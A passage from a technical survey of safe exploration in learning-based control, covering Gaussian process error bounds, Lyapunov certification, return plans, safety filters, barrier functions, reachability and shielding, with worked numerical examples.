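Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, derive an error bound that doesn't require knowing the length scales in advance. They assume that f is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose length scales come from a known prior distribution. The data then give a likely range for each length scale. To get the error bound, they take the model's uncertainty at the shortest plausible length scales, which is the most cautious choice, and multiply it by a factor large enough for the whole range.

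If f is treated as random, no norm bound is necessary, but the probability is then an average over all the functions that the prior could produce. Fiedler and colleagues want a guarantee for the one fixed function that describes the machine. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) treats f as random and derives a Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability.

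Capone and colleagues' theoretical value of β can be very large. It exceeds 280 with one input, a length scale known to within a factor of two, and a hundred measurements of size 1 with noise of 0.1. They set β to 2 in their experiments, which therefore tested the wider σ(z) but not the theorem. On a robot-arm data set with 21 inputs and 5,000 training points, 2 per cent of test values fell outside the limits, compared with 98 per cent for an ordinary Gaussian process. On Boston house prices, with 450 training points, 35 per cent fell outside, compared with 48 per cent for the ordinary Gaussian process.

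Each approach replaces the known norm bound with a different assumption:

| Work | Assumption in place of a known B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler and colleagues | Known Lipschitz constant and maximum noise | Safety with certainty |
| Tokmak and colleagues | The true norm follows the same distribution as those of random functions | Safety with a chosen probability and confidence |
| Wenzel and colleagues | Extra smoothness; exact, safe measurements on a dense grid | An estimate that becomes exact as the grid gets finer |
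| Capone and colleagues | f is a random draw from a Gaussian process; a prior for its length scales | Error limits with a chosen probability, averaged over possible functions |

If a machine must not fail even once, the Lipschitz assumption is the easiest to defend, because an engineer can often derive the Lipschitz constant L before the first test. However, exploration is slow. Each measurement certifies only a ball whose radius is the safety margin divided by L, and covering much of a high-dimensional space takes a vast number of these balls.

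## Guarantees based on stability

A calibrated model bounds the error of a one-step prediction, but a safe learner also has to know what will happen at every later step. Chaining predictions soon stops being useful because each one starts from a less certain state than the last. A *Lyapunov function* avoids this problem by reducing long-term safety to a condition on a single step. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) combined this tool from control theory with a learned model. They proved that a learner can improve its policy, and enlarge the region in which the policy is safe, without leaving that region to collect data.

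### A quantity that falls at every step

A Lyapunov function v assigns a number to each state. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and under the policy π it has to fall at every step until the system reaches the target:

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x).

The energy of a hanging pendulum is an example, since friction reduces it until the pendulum comes to rest.

The *level set* V(c) contains all states with v(x) ≤ c. If v falls everywhere in V(c) except at the target, then V(c) is a region of attraction. The system cannot leave V(c), because each step leads to a state with a lower value, which also belongs to V(c). It must also approach the target. For any a > 0, continuity guarantees a smallest decrease m > 0 among the states with values between a and c, so v falls by at least m at every step until it drops below a.

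The condition has to hold on the whole level set. Suppose v = x² and the system moves from 0.9 to −0.7. Then v falls from 0.81 to 0.49, but if the system diverges after that, 0.9 was not a safe starting state.

The running example is the system x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) on the interval from −1 to 1, with its target at 0. Without control, the state grows by 20 per cent per step. The policy u = −0.7x halves the state at each step, so v = x² falls to a quarter of its value. Every level set inside the interval is then a region of attraction, but a learner that doesn't know the dynamics has to establish this from data.

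### Certifying a region with a learned model

The learner starts with a policy that works in a small region around the target, and repeats these steps:

1. For each state x and action u, calculate an upper bound on the next value of v. If the model predicts the next state μ(x, u) with an error of at most βσ(x, u), the bound is U(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u).
2. Lay a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. A grid point passes the test if U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − Lτ, where L = L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v.
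3. Choose the policy π that gives the largest level set V(c) in which all grid points pass.
4. List the safe pairs of state and action. These are the pairs with x in V(c) and U(x, u) ≤ c.
5. Take a measurement at the safe pair where the next value of v is most uncertain.
6. Update the model.

L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. The margin Lτ extends the result from the grid points to the states between them. At a state within τ of a grid point, v differs from its value at the grid point by at most L_v τ. The action differs by at most L_π τ, so state and action together differ by at most (1 + L_π)τ. The next state then differs by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and its value by at most L_v L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The two bounds on v add up to Lτ. If v falls by more than Lτ in one step from the grid point, it also falls in one step from the neighbouring state.

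In the example, v = x² has a slope of at most 2 on the interval, so L_v = 2. With L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 1, L is 2 × 1.2 × 2 + 2 = 6.8. For τ = 0.01 the grid needs about 100 points, and v has to fall by more than 0.068 at each of them.

The model does not have to be very accurate to pass this test. Under u = −0.7x, v falls by 0.75x². If the model's prediction is correct but its error bound is βσ, the learner can prove a fall of only 0.75x² − 2βσ.

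| State x | Actual fall in v | Error bound on the next state must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0675 | Fails even with a perfect model |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.026 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

At x = 0.8, the learner can certify the policy even if the next state might be 0.2 away from the prediction. This partly answers how much of a system the learner must identify before it can be safe. The required accuracy depends on how strongly the policy pulls the system back toward the target, and the learner needs the most accuracy near the target.

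An exploratory action can increase v as long as it keeps the system in V(c), where the current policy serves as a backup. Suppose the certified region reaches from −0.6 to 0.6, so c = 0.36, and the error bound at x = 0.3 is 0.05. The predicted next state must then lie within about ±0.51, so the safe actions range from −0.87 to 0.15. The action 0.15 pushes the system outwards, but the policy can bring it back.

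The certified region can grow because a measurement also limits what can happen nearby. The version of the algorithm in the proofs calculates this limit from Lipschitz constants. At x = 0.6, v falls by 0.27, which is 0.202 more than the test requires. Dividing this margin by the Lipschitz constant, 6.8, gives about 0.03, so all state-action pairs within that distance must pass too. The practical version uses the Gaussian process's bounds at the neighbouring states directly, which usually lets the region grow faster.

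If some states are forbidden, for instance because of a wall, Berkenkamp's dissertation keeps c below the smallest value of v at those states. With a wall at 0.7, c must be less than 0.49. This also rules out the states below −0.7, where there is no wall, because the level sets of x² are symmetric.

### The gap around the target

Since v cannot drop below zero, it cannot fall by more than 0.068 from a state where v(x) ≤ 0.068. In the example, this excludes every state with |x| below about 0.26, however good the model and the policy are. A finer grid narrows this gap only slowly, because the gap's width is proportional to the square root of τ, so using a hundred times as many points makes it only ten times narrower.

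The gap is wider for weaker policies. Under u = −0.3x, each step multiplies the state by 0.9, and v falls by enough only when |x| is above 0.60. Under u = −0.23x, the factor is 0.97, and v does not fall by enough at any state in the interval, even though the system converges.

The starting policy covers the gap because, by assumption, it brings the system to the target from every state in an initial safe set. The algorithm therefore exempts that policy's actions in the set from the test. Before it has any data, it sets the upper bound on v at the next state to v(x) − Lτ for these actions. Close to the target this number is negative, so it cannot be a true bound on v. The safety argument there has to rest on the starting policy, which takes the system the rest of the way to the target once v has fallen far enough for the system to enter the initial set. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction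 for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) had used a similar arrangement for a single fixed policy, with a certified region made up of the initial set and the largest level set that passes the test.

The initial set must therefore be at least as wide as the gap. If the engineer knows only that the starting policy works within ±0.1, the grid points between 0.1 and 0.26 can never pass, so the region can never grow on this grid, whatever data the learner collects. The exemption also applies only to the starting policy. If the learner trains a new policy that acts differently close to the target, the initial assumption does not guarantee that the new policy converges there.

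### What the theorems guarantee

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, if all grid points in V(c) pass the test, V(c) is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ (Theorem 2). They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm certifies during learning lies inside the true region of attraction of the policy in use at that stage (Theorem 3). Both theorems work with any calibrated model.

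Theorem 4 adds the collection of data. It requires a Gaussian process model, a norm bound B on the error of the prior model, and a finite list of candidate actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then hold together:

- Every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction.
- No measurement at a safe pair takes the system out of the true region of attraction.
- After a finite number of measurements, the safe pairs include all those that an *oracle* could find.

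The oracle is a hypothetical method that starts from the same safe set. It has the Lipschitz constants and, for every pair it has certified, the next value of v to within ε. It also always finds the best policy in the allowed class. Matching the oracle means the learner eventually certifies almost everything that any method could certify with the same prior knowledge.

However, the third guarantee does not mean that the learner finds the whole true region of attraction, because the oracle has to use the same Lyapunov function, grid and margin as the learner. If the initial set in the example reaches only ±0.1, the oracle cannot expand it either, so the learner matches the oracle without certifying anything new.

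The proof shows that n measurements are enough once

n / (β²γ) ≥ C q L_v² (N + 1) / ε².

Here q is the number of state variables, γ the information gain, and N the number of grid pairs that an oracle with perfect knowledge could certify. C equals 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ₀²), where σ₀ is the noise level. (The theorem as printed has L_v² in the denominator, but its proof puts it in the numerator, where it belongs, since a steeper v makes the next value harder to predict.)

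Suppose the example has 100 states and 100 actions, so N = 10,000, and ε = σ₀ = 0.1. Even if β stayed at 4 and γ at 20, the bound would require about 2.2 billion measurements. The bound shows that safe exploration finishes, but not that it finishes in a practical amount of time.

### The pendulum experiment

A simplified algorithm was tested on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. Its prior model had too low a mass and no friction, so the starting policy pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. The learner replaced this policy with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger than at the start, and the new policy brought the rod upright far more effectively.

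The pendulum never fell, but the guarantee of Theorem 2 does not formally apply to this run because β was fixed at 2. The main evidence that the certified region was correct is that it lay inside the true region of attraction, which could be checked in simulation.

The Lyapunov function in the experiment was the estimated total future cost under the policy. This is a natural choice because, without discounting, the future cost falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. With discounting, which the experiment used, it may not fall. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a future cost of 50, for example, it falls only if the next step costs more than 1. An unsuitable function does not make the method unsafe, because the grid test rejects states where the function does not fall.

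### Which premises safety depends on

Some premises determine whether the certified region is really safe, and others affect only how large it becomes.

The designer can calculate the Lipschitz constants L_v and L_π from the chosen functions, although the calculated value is usually conservative for a neural network policy. But the third constant, L_f, is an assumption about the machine. If the true L_f in the example were 3 instead of 1.2, the margin would have to be 0.14. A grid point where v falls by 0.1 would still pass the test with the assumed margin of 0.068, even though v might rise at a state next to it.

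The starting policy must stabilise the true system at a known target. Suppose the example had an unmodelled push of 0.05 per step, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + 0.05. Under u = −0.7x, the state would settle at 0.1 instead of 0. The thrust needed to hover is similarly uncertain for a drone with an unknown payload. In their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues note that one cannot prove convergence to an unknown equilibrium, though one could still show that the state remains bounded.

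The theorems allow noisy measurements but require the dynamics to be free of noise. Berkenkamp's dissertation lets the learner collect data from a system with random disturbances, but analyses stability only for the noise-free version. If the disturbances in the example were at most 0.1, one could add L_v × 0.1 = 0.2 to the margin. This would widen the gap around the target from 0.26 to 0.52, and the system could at best stay near the target without settling there. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) instead works with regions of attraction that hold with a certain probability.

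Theorem 4 also assumes that the learner can measure at any safe state-action pair it chooses. This is easy in a simulation, but a real machine has to travel to the chosen state and may be unable to reach some states. The dissertation calls this scheme idealised. How far a learner can explore without resets is a separate problem.

Step 3 requires finding the best policy and the largest level set together, which no known method can do in general. The practical algorithm first improves the policy by gradient descent, with a penalty for failing the grid test, and then certifies a region for the new policy. If the region is smaller than before, the learner can go back to the old policy. This procedure preserves the safety argument but gives up the comparison with the oracle. The algorithm also tries only actions close to the current policy's, because data about very different actions rarely help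 to enlarge the region. The learner therefore never has to identify what those different actions would do.

The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. Only the certification uses the grid, so this slow computation can run between experiments while the machine keeps using an earlier certified policy. The margin can also be smaller if the designer uses local Lipschitz constants for v, as in the pendulum experiment. In the running example, the slope of v near x is about 2|x|, and using this instead of 2 everywhere would shrink the gap from 0.26 to roughly 0.07. For higher dimensions, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest grids that are fine only where necessary.

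### Learning the Lyapunov function

A poor choice of the Lyapunov function v can leave much of the safe region uncertified. If the true region of attraction in a one-dimensional system runs from −0.3 to 1, the level sets of v = x² can cover at most the part from −0.3 to 0.3, less than half of it. In two dimensions, the level sets of a quadratic function are ellipses, which rarely match the shape of a real region of attraction.

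*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) trains a neural network to fit v to the region. It defines v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a neural network whose output is zero only at the target. The design ensures this by making each layer at least as wide as the one before and building each weight matrix to map only the zero vector to zero. This makes v positive away from the target whatever weights training produces, so the only condition left to check is that v decreases as the system moves.

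Training starts from a certified level set. The algorithm samples states from a slightly larger level set and simulates the system from each one for several steps. It labels a state safe if the simulation ends in the certified set, because the system is known to converge from there. The algorithm then adjusts the network so that the level set includes the safe states and excludes the others, certifies a new region, and repeats.

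On a simulated pendulum, the learned function certified most of the true region of attraction, and more than either of two standard alternatives, a quadratic function and a sixth-degree polynomial. The polynomial's certified region was small because it was designed without accounting for the motor's torque limit, which drastically changes the dynamics.

Richards and colleagues do not guarantee that the certified region grows. It can shrink during training, most often near the target, where v is almost flat. Training also requires trajectories that start outside this region, and a learner cannot safely run those on an unknown machine. Richards and colleagues suggest simulating them with the average prediction of a Gaussian process instead. Errors in that prediction could give v a bad shape, but they would not make the certificate unsafe as long as the final check used the model's upper bounds.

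### Verification without sample points

More recent methods check whole cells of the state space instead of testing points and adding a Lipschitz margin. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The controller first imitates a standard linear controller, and the Lyapunov network then adapts to it. Finally, a search procedure looks for states where the Lyapunov function fails to decrease, and the controller and Lyapunov network train together on those states.

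To verify the result, the method divides the region into boxes and solves an optimisation program for each one, which gives an upper limit on the change in v over all states inside. If the limit is negative, v falls everywhere in the box. The program represents the networks exactly and bounds the dynamics above and below with linear functions. Because the system could leave the verified region in a single discrete time step, the method also calculates the lowest value of v among the states just outside the region that the system could reach in one step. Any level set below that value is safe.

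These methods still have trouble near the target, where the decrease in v approaches zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the verification. They note that, under further conditions, the result can show that the system stays close to the target, but not that the system converges to it.

They also assume that the dynamics are known, but a safe learner has to learn them. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is closer to the learner's situation. Verification programs have to prove the stability of a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor whose dynamics are given by a trained neural network. A proof would apply to that network. Extending it to the real quadrotor would require a bound on the network's error, and v would have to fall for every next state within that bound.

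Other methods use solvers that try to prove a formula for every point in a region. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses such a solver to check a Lyapunov function made of a quadratic term and a neural network. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a solver of this kind verified a controller, learned from data, that holds an iron ball at a fixed height. The controller's actual region of attraction was larger than the certified one. *Hyperlyve* (2026) aims for exact certificates for deep networks, while *SCORE* (2026) certifies regions statistically, based on the theory of extreme values.

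### Stability without a model

*Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no model, grid or Lipschitz constants. The learner has a *critic*, a network that estimates the future cost of an action. At each step, the algorithm tries to update the critic so that its value is at least a fixed amount lower than at the last successful update and lies between two limits that depend on the distance from the target. If the update succeeds, the learner may choose the next action; otherwise, a known stabilising policy chooses it for that step.

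Since the critic's value cannot drop below zero, only a limited number of updates can succeed. With a starting value of 10 and a required drop of 0.1 per update, the limit is 99. After the last successful update, the known policy takes over permanently and brings the system to the target. In simulations of a mobile robot, the combination performed better than the known policy alone.

CALF needs a much stronger assumption about the known policy. Because the algorithm does not check in advance where the learner's actions lead, that policy has to stabilise the system from every state, not only in a small region around the target. The guarantee also covers only convergence, not whether the system stays within limits chosen in advance. If the known policy can swing a fallen pendulum back up, the learner could let the pendulum fall without violating the guarantee, as long as it ended upright.

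## Guarantees based on a way back to safety

With a Lyapunov function, the learner has to certify a whole region before it can use any of it. A less demanding approach is to check only the path the system is about to take. The learner may try an action if it has verified that the system can then return to a set of states already known to be safe.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The road's grip is the same everywhere but unknown, so the brakes could slow the car by anything from 4 to 8 metres per second squared, and stopping takes at most 50 metres. Once a second, the learner decides whether to brake. At 75 metres from the wall, the car can keep its speed for another second, because 55 metres will remain. At 55 metres it has to brake, because another second would leave only 35. If the car then loses 8 metres per second in the first second, the learner can infer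 that the grip is good. The car is now 39 metres from the wall at 12 metres per second and needs only 9 metres to stop, so the learner can release the brakes.

### Why the rule works

The rule requires a safe set S and a backup policy that, starting from any state in S, keeps the system in the permitted region X for ever. For the car, S contains every state in which the car is stopped short of the wall, and the backup policy is to keep the brakes on. A *return plan* is a finite sequence of actions that, under all plausible dynamics, keeps the system in X and ends in S.

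The claim is that at every step the system is in X and the learner has a return plan. The proof is by induction:

- **Start.** The system begins in S, where following the backup policy is already a return plan.
- **Next step.** Suppose the claim holds at step t. The learner searches for a new return plan that begins with the action it wants to try. If it finds one, it takes that action and stores the rest of the plan. If it doesn't, it takes the next action of the plan it stored earlier. Either way the next state is in X, and the rest of the plan still leads to S. When a plan runs out, the system is in S and the backup policy takes over.

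The proof assumes that the true dynamics are among the plausible ones, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the model is calibrated. It does not need to assume anything about how well the learner searches, because a poor search makes the learner more cautious but not less safe.

### Predictive control with growing ellipsoids

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) turned this rule into an algorithm, which Koller and colleagues extended to reinforcement learning tasks in 2019. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The hard part is verifying a plan when every predicted state is uncertain.

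They write the dynamics as f = h + g, where h is a known prior model and g is its unknown error, which a Gaussian process learns. An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q represents the uncertain state. It contains all x with (x − p)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − p) ≤ 1. Each step of the prediction works as follows:

1. Replace h with its linear approximation at the centre, which has the matrix A for the state. This turns the ellipsoid into another one with shape matrix AQAᵀ. The Gaussian process's prediction at the centre shifts it.
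2. Bound the remaining error in each state variable by βσ + L_∇h l²/2 + L_g l. Here σ is the model's uncertainty at the centre, and l is the largest distance from the centre to the edge. L_∇h limits how fast the slope of h changes, and L_g how fast g changes.
3. These bounds form a box. Enclose it in a second ellipsoid, and find an ellipsoid that contains the sum of the two.

The plan is valid if all the ellipsoids lie in X, the last one lies in S, and the actions stay within their limits. These conditions are easy to check when the regions have flat sides, because an ellipsoid satisfies the limit aᵀx ≤ b exactly when aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b.

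Enclosing one shape in another adds states that the system cannot reach. With four state variables, for example, the ellipsoid around the box in step 3 is twice as wide as the box along each axis. A larger problem is that errors grow from step to step. In the earlier example x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), an initial error of 0.01 becomes 0.01 × 1.2²⁰, or about 0.38, after 20 steps. The model also adds a new error at every step:

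| Steps ahead | Initial error of 0.01, no new errors | No initial error, new error of 0.01 per step | The same new errors, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.26 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 1.87 | 0.020 |

If S is the interval from −0.3 to 0.3, the third column rules out any plan longer than ten steps, even though the true system might follow such a plan safely.

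The last column shows the effect of planning corrections in advance. The learner plans to apply u = k − 0.7(x − p) instead of a fixed action k, so each step halves any deviation from the predicted centre p. The plan must leave enough of the actuator's range free for these corrections. Koller and colleagues fix the strength of this feedback beforehand because optimising it along with the plan proved difficult.

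Their theorem gives the joint safety guarantee described earlier, assuming no process noise and exact knowledge of the current state. A planner can allow for measurement error by starting from an ellipsoid instead of a point. The 2018 paper required the backup policy to keep the system inside S, whereas the 2019 version lets the system leave S as long as it stays in X. Neither version guarantees that the learner finds a new plan at every step, so the learner must store the old one.

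### Experiments with return plans

Koller and colleagues first had a learner explore a simulated pendulum only to gather information. It could start each of 300 measurements from any state that had a return plan. With one-step plans, it could go only one step beyond the safe set and soon had little left to discover. Four-step plans gave the most information. With five-step plans, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the learner became too cautious. Four-step plans also worked best when the learner had to explore in a single run of 200 steps.

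In a second task, a cart had to travel along a rail from −2 to 2.6 and stop before the rail ended at 3, without letting its pole fall. The learner made two plans that shared their first action, using a two-step return plan to ensure safety and a longer plan to estimate performance. The comparison controller had only the longer plan, with approximate limits on the probability of a violation. Each setting ran for eight episodes, repeated six times.

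| Length of performance plan | Crashes without return plan | Crashes with return plan | Final cost without return plan | Final cost with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | Over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are averages over runs without a crash. With a 15-step performance plan, the return plan prevented crashes and barely reduced performance. With a 5-step plan, the learner was still safe but did very badly at the task.

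No crashes in 48 episodes is good evidence that return plans help, but the true crash rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the experiments fixed β at 2. The experiments also used a backup policy derived from the true dynamics, which a real learner would not know.

### Filters that correct a learner's actions

A *safety filter* lets any learning algorithm propose actions and changes them only when necessary. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a predictive version. At each step, it searches for a return plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. If the proposed action begins a valid plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the filter finds no plan of the full length N, it tries N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. The rest of the previous plan, with small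 corrections, is always a candidate.

Instead of calculating ellipsoids, the filter predicts a single path and tightens the limits along it. At i steps ahead, it multiplies each limit by 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − √ρ).

The number ε allows for model error, and ρ describes how quickly a controller could cancel a deviation from the path. With the values from the pendulum experiment, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits are 38 per cent tighter at the end of a 20-step plan. At 58 steps, no permitted states would be left. The filter also keeps its plans in regions where the model is accurate enough.

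In the experiment, the learner had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. The safe set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of the hanging position. The learner succeeded after eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without exceeding the limit. The same learner exceeded it without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

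Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε there is some level of model error below which the filter is safe with the chosen probability. The theorem does not specify that level, so they suggest finding it by simulation, which is how they chose the pendulum's settings. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

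Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues use an ensemble of neural networks instead in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026). Their filter allows a plan only where the networks' disagreement is small compared with the noise they predict. They prove that the predicted ellipsoids contain every reachable state if the networks have negligible bias and do not underestimate the noise in this region. In a cart-pole test with known bounds on noise and smoothness, 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the ellipsoids. For the full learning experiments, they simplified the filter in ways that remove the guarantee. The simplified filter still led to fewer violations than an earlier neural-network filter, especially on the cart-pole and a simulated drone.

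### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* φ replaces the return plan with a condition on a single step. It is positive inside a safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. An action u is allowed if

φ(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α) φ(x),

where α is between 0 and 1. The value of φ can then shrink by at most a fraction α per step and never becomes negative. With a learned model, the condition has to hold for the worst plausible next state:

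φ(μ(x, u)) − L_φ βσ(x, u) ≥ (1 − α) φ(x).

Here μ(x, u) is the predicted next state, βσ(x, u) bounds its error, and L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of φ. A filter applies the allowed action closest to the one the learner proposes. For continuous-time systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the corresponding condition is linear in u, so the filter can find this action by solving a small quadratic program.

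With this approach, there may be no allowed action. Take x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) again, with limits of ±1 on the state and ±0.1 on the action, and α = 0.2. The obvious choice is φ(x) = 1 − |x|. At x = 0.9, the strongest inward action, u = −0.1, gives a next state of 0.98, so φ falls from 0.1 to 0.02, but the condition requires at least 0.08. From any state beyond 0.5, the system eventually leaves the limits whatever the controller does, because each step adds 0.2x and the action can subtract at most 0.1.

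If the dynamics are known, φ(x) = 0.5 − |x| solves the problem. But suppose the model's prediction can be wrong by 0.02. At x = 0.45, the strongest push just satisfies the tightened condition and could lead to 0.46. From 0.46, even the strongest push might lead to 0.472, where φ is 0.028 instead of the required 0.032. An action can therefore pass the test and leave the system in a state where no action passes and the filter has no stored plan to use.

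Choosing φ(x) = 0.4 − |x| avoids this, because every state in the safe set then has an allowed action, even if the error always pushes the system outwards. To find such a function, the designer must account for both the actuator's limits and the model's error, which amounts to finding a set that is control invariant under all plausible dynamics. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that this becomes harder as the number of state variables grows.

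### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set instead of leaving the designer to guess it. It treats control as a game in which the controller picks the action and an opponent picks the worst plausible outcome. The value V(x) is the smallest margin to the limits that the controller can guarantee over the whole future. In discrete time it satisfies

V(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over x′ of V(x′) },

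where m(x) is the margin at the present state and x′ ranges over the plausible next states. The safe set contains all states with V(x) ≥ 0. In continuous time, V solves a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

A computer starts with V = m and applies the formula repeatedly. In the example, m(x) = 1 − |x| and the error is at most 0.02. Over the first three rounds, the set of states with V ≥ 0 shrinks from ±1 to ±0.9, ±0.82 and ±0.75. It eventually approaches ±0.4, which is the set that φ had to describe. Stopping early is unsafe, because after three rounds the set still includes states from which the controller can guarantee only three more steps within the limits.

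Fisac and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to learning in systems with uncertain dynamics. The learner acts freely inside the safe set, and a safe controller takes over when the system is about to leave it. The computed set is the largest that is safe under the assumed uncertainty, so the controller has to intervene only at the set's boundary. The method can also handle irregularly shaped permitted regions.

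However, the computer has to store V on a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per variable and eight bytes per value, a cart-pole with four variables needs 0.8 gigabytes, and a system with six needs 8 terabytes. The computer also has to recompute V to benefit from an improved model. Predictive filters avoid the grid by examining one path at a time, but they have to solve an optimisation problem before every action. Frauenknecht and colleagues list the slowness of this step among their method's main limitations.

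### Recovery-based shielding

The optimisation becomes unnecessary if every return plan has the same form: one action from the learner, followed by the backup policy. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, checks each proposed action this way:

1. Use a Gaussian process model to predict the state after the learner's action and after each later step under a linear backup policy, up to N steps ahead. Approximate each prediction by a normal distribution.
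2. Draw an ellipsoid around each mean, z standard deviations wide.
3. Apply the learner's action if all the ellipsoids lie in the permitted region and the last one lies in the safe set. Otherwise, apply the backup policy's action.

If the plan certified at step t fails with probability at most ε_t, the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the ε_t. With a risk of 0.0001 per step, the system is safe with probability at least 98 per cent over 200 steps and 90 per cent over 1,000, provided the model is calibrated. Unlike Koller and colleagues' bound, this one weakens over time, because random disturbances to the system create a new risk at each step. The designer can cap the total risk by shrinking ε_t over time. One schedule that limits the total to 1 per cent widens the ellipsoids from 3.1 standard deviations at the first step to 6 at the thousandth.

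The normal approximation makes it possible to check small risks with little computation. Verifying a risk of 0.0001 by simulation, with 99 per cent confidence, would take about 46,000 simulated runs for every action. However, the proof also relies on the approximation, which does not always hold. In the tasks with obstacles, Goodall's own statistical tests rejected it at every prediction from the twelfth step on.

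The proof also has a gap. It shows that each ellipsoid contains the state with probability 1 − ε_t, but the plan succeeds only if the state is in all of them. In general, the risks of the N steps add up. With the default N of 20, the guarantee over 200 steps would fall from 98 to about 60 per cent. The true risk may be much lower, since in most steps of a recovery the state does not come close to violating a constraint.

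Goodall tested the shielding method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. At the end of training, it had no violations in any task. Two standard methods that limit only the expected cost did worse, and one of them violated the constraint in every final test on four tasks. Among the methods with no violations, shielding had the highest reward in five tasks and tied for the highest in two, although two of its competitors had exact models and faced no disturbances.

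However, these results describe the trained system. Violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated. This is a serious limitation for safe exploration, because the guarantee does not cover the dangerous period when the learner is still collecting the data it needs.

### Safety without progress

None of these safety proofs requires the learner to make progress. If a planner never found a new return plan, the system would follow the backup policy forever, and the induction argument would still hold. Something similar happened in Goodall's hardest task, which used a simulated one-legged robot with eleven observed variables. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned the full reward for doing so, but the safe set around its balanced position was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step.

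A filter can also block progress when a good safe action exists. Koller and colleagues give an example in which a system moves along the whole numbers by −1, 0 or 1 per step and must not go below 0. The lowest cost is at −1 and the second lowest is at 1. Starting from 0, a learner that ignores the limit always proposes a step of −1. The filter replaces it with the nearest safe action, 0, so the system never moves, although a step of 1 would reach the best safe state.

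Planning safety and performance together, as in the cart task, solves this particular problem because the learner then compares only actions that have a return plan. It still evaluates those actions with its current model, which may be wrong about regions the learner has not explored. In the cart task, the learner found no reasonable strategy without the longer performance plan.

Filtering actions during training does not by itself make the learned policy safe. Goodall found that the final policies could still be unsafe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Wabersich and Zeilinger state that their filter is meant only to keep the system safe and may not control it well. A proof that exploration leads to a good policy would also have to show that the permitted actions provide enough data. Some newer predictive controllers do guarantee enough data.

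## Guarantees on expected cost

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL are three algorithms that come with proofs of both safety during learning and good performance in the end. As and colleagues introduced ActSafe, and overlapping teams at ETH Zurich followed with the other two in 2026. All three limit only the expected total cost of an episode, so they allow an occasional costly run. In return, the learner needs neither a region that it can never leave nor a return plan at every step. It needs a policy π that satisfies

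J(π, f′) ≤ d for all plausible dynamics f′,

where J(π, f′) is the expected cost of an episode under π if the dynamics are f′, and d is the budget. If the model is calibrated, π is then also within budget under the true dynamics f.

Checking this condition requires finding the plausible dynamics with the highest expected cost. No known method can do that in general, because there are infinitely many functions to search. The three algorithms differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

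### From model errors to errors in cost

All three proofs need to know how far a small error in the model can change the expected cost. They assume Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₀, a cost of at most C per step and, in ActSafe and SBSRL, episodes of T steps. Then

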